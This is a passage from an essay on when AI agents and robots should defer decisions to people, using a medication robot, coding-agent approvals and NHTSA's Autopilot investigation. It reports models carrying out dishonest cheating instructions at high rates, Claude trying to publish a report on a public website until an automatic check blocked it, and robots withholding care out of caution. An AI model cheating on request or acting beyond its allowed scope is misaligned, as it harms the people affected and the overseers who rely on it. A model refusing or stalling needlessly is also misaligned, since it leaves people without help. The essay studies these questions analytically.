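People could get the machine to cheat with any of these methods, but the dial let them do so without spelling out a lie. When people instead gave fully dishonest instructions in ordinary language, machines carried them out about 60% of the time in a tax task and 95% in the die task, compared with roughly 25–40% for human agents. The language models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the machines' figures may have changed more than the people's.

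Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do. The same applies when a robot asks a person to decide. If the medication robot had a dial marked "patient comfort", a supervisor could turn it up and the robot might give drugs that nobody had explicitly permitted. If the robot instead asked for permission to give a particular dose to a particular patient, the supervisor would have to take responsibility for the answer.

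### When the person knows no more than the machine

The condition that the person must judge better than the machine is too strict. Scheutz and Malle's medication robot, for example, needs its supervisor's permission even though it already knows that the painkiller is safe.

The patient's own decisions are an even clearer case. If the patient refuses a drug, the robot should not give it, even if the robot may know more about drugs and correctly predicts that this one would help, because it is the patient's body. The robot would still have to ask people for their consent even if it had always predicted correctly what they would agree to.

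So the person must either be likely to judge better than the robot or have a right to decide. The other conditions still apply. Someone who doesn't know what they are deciding has hardly used their right to decide, just as a patient who signs a consent form without learning what the operation involves hasn't really consented.

A person's right to decide also has limits. Slavkovik and colleagues, whose scheme lets users override some refusals, ask who has the right to risk damaging a robot taxi when a passenger orders it to drive off the road. The passenger can accept a risk to themselves, but the car belongs to the taxi company. A robot that defers to whoever is nearby may get an answer from someone with no right to give it.

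One of Anthropic's own cases suggests that good judgement and authority can come from different places. After failing to upload a report to an internal company drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public website. An automatic check blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The check was better placed to notice the danger, but the user or the company had the authority to decide where the report should go. The user also got a single, specific question instead of one more in a long series of requests.

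Sometimes the person with the right to decide is wrong more often than the machine. Suppose the machine makes mistakes in 1% of cases and the person in 10%. Most people would accept the extra mistakes when patients are choosing their own treatment. They would be much less willing to accept them from an official who insists on approving every fire alarm before it sounds, because the official's mistakes would harm other people.

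### The offline supervisor and the unread request

The revised test gives different results for the medication robot and for a user who approves a coding agent's requests unread:

| Condition | Medication robot, supervisor offline | User who approves requests unread |
|---|---|---|
| Can answer in time | No | Yes |
| Has the information | Not while the line is down | No |
| Has authority and means | Has authority but can't use it | Usually both |
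| Judges better or has a right to decide | Has a right to decide | Often has a right to decide, but judges badly |
| Acceptable fallback | No, the patient stays in pain | Usually, because the agent pauses |
| Someone answerable | Unclear | The user, but only in name |

A robot that keeps calling its supervisor on a dead phone line hasn't deferred to anyone. It should record that it withheld the drug that morning, not that it was waiting for the supervisor. But failing the test doesn't by itself entitle the robot to give the drug.

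A decision made in advance could solve the problem. For example, a doctor could authorise the robot to give one dose of a named painkiller if the patient is in severe pain and nobody answers for ten minutes. The doctor has the authority and remains answerable, and the robot doesn't need a connection. But the doctor can't know in advance how the patient will be, so the permission should depend on things the robot can check reliably, such as when the patient last had a dose.

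If a user has stopped reading requests, a second reviewer would probably start skimming too. The agent should instead make fewer requests, explain in plain language what each action would do, and treat a refusal as applying to the result as well as the method. It also helps if the user can undo an action, because correcting it after seeing what it did is often easier than predicting the effect of a command. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

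A handover that falls short of this test may still be the best option available, since most of the conditions are matters of degree. So even if hardly any handover passes, machines need not end up deciding everything. An office manager who receives most of an AI model's cases, as in the benchmark where one model escalated nearly 80% of them, can still catch some mistakes. The test is most useful for finding out what to repair, and for stopping a company from counting a nominal approval as a safeguard.

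### Delaying and declining have victims too

A machine can also avoid a decision by waiting or refusing the task, but someone may suffer as a result, often someone other than the person who benefits from the caution. When a robot withholds an unauthorised dose of pain relief, the patient stays in pain while the hospital avoids the risk of giving it. When Waymo's stopped cars held up an ambulance, the person waiting for it had no say in how the cars asked for help.

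Suppose a hospital's robots wait ten minutes for permission before medicating each of 100 patients, and this prevents one wrong dose. The patients spend a total of nearly 17 hours in avoidable pain. That may well be worth it if the wrong dose would have done serious harm. But if the hospital records errors and not waiting times, its records will show only the benefit.

A delay is justified only if there is some reason to expect that waiting will improve the decision, the people affected can bear the wait, and someone is answerable for it. If the people affected know that the machine is waiting and for how long, they may be able to get help elsewhere. The patient with the medication robot could perhaps phone a neighbour.

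Declining a task shifts it to someone else only if that person takes it on. If the robot refuses to give the drug and a nurse in the next room takes over, we can judge the refusal like any other handover, by whether the nurse knows about it, has access to the medicine and arrives soon enough. If nobody takes over, the patient goes without the drug. A refusal months in advance is much easier to defend. If a care company announces that its robots never handle medicines, the patient's family can arrange for a nurse to visit.

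Companies may have a reason to prefer robots that hold back, because in some of the coal mine experiments people blamed a robot less for standing by than for acting. A robot designed to minimize blame might therefore wait too long, and the harm from the delay would be harder to see than the harm from a wrong dose.

### Designers who could have prevented the conflict

A robot's designers decide whom it can call, what its requests look like, and what it does when nobody answers. If it withholds a drug after ten minutes without a reply, that is largely the designers' decision, even though they made it long before and had never heard of the patient.

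NHTSA applied similar reasoning to Autopilot. In 2022 it said that a driver's misuse of a system does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the system's design. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results of the longer investigation that followed. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and could determine how the driver responded in 135 of them. In 82% of those 135, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

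The regulator concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with few limits on how they could use Autopilot. The drivers had met Tesla's own monitoring requirements. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot also resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed. This could discourage the involvement that Autopilot depended on. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023, accepting that its controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances.

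None of this excuses the drivers. NHTSA could measure how early the hazard was visible in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. The driver can be fully to blame for not looking while the company is also to blame for a design that made this likely, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them.

Onlookers may blame a robot's designers less than the person it hands the decision to. In another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the first player could choose the fair split or leave the choice to the second player, but couldn't choose the unfair split directly. An unfair result was therefore possible only if the first player gave up the chance to guarantee a fair one. When the second player chose the unfair split, receivers took 1.53 points from the first player and 2.85 from the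 second. If people judge robots the same way, a nurse who misses a call at six in the morning will get more blame than the company that gave the robot only one number to ring.

Designers can't foresee every conflict that a different design might have avoided, so it seems reasonable to blame them only for those they could have foreseen. A company that relies on users to catch dangerous commands can now read that testers missed 86% of them. The designers of a home-care robot already know that wireless connections fail, so they should decide in advance what the robot may do for a patient in pain when its supervisor can't answer.
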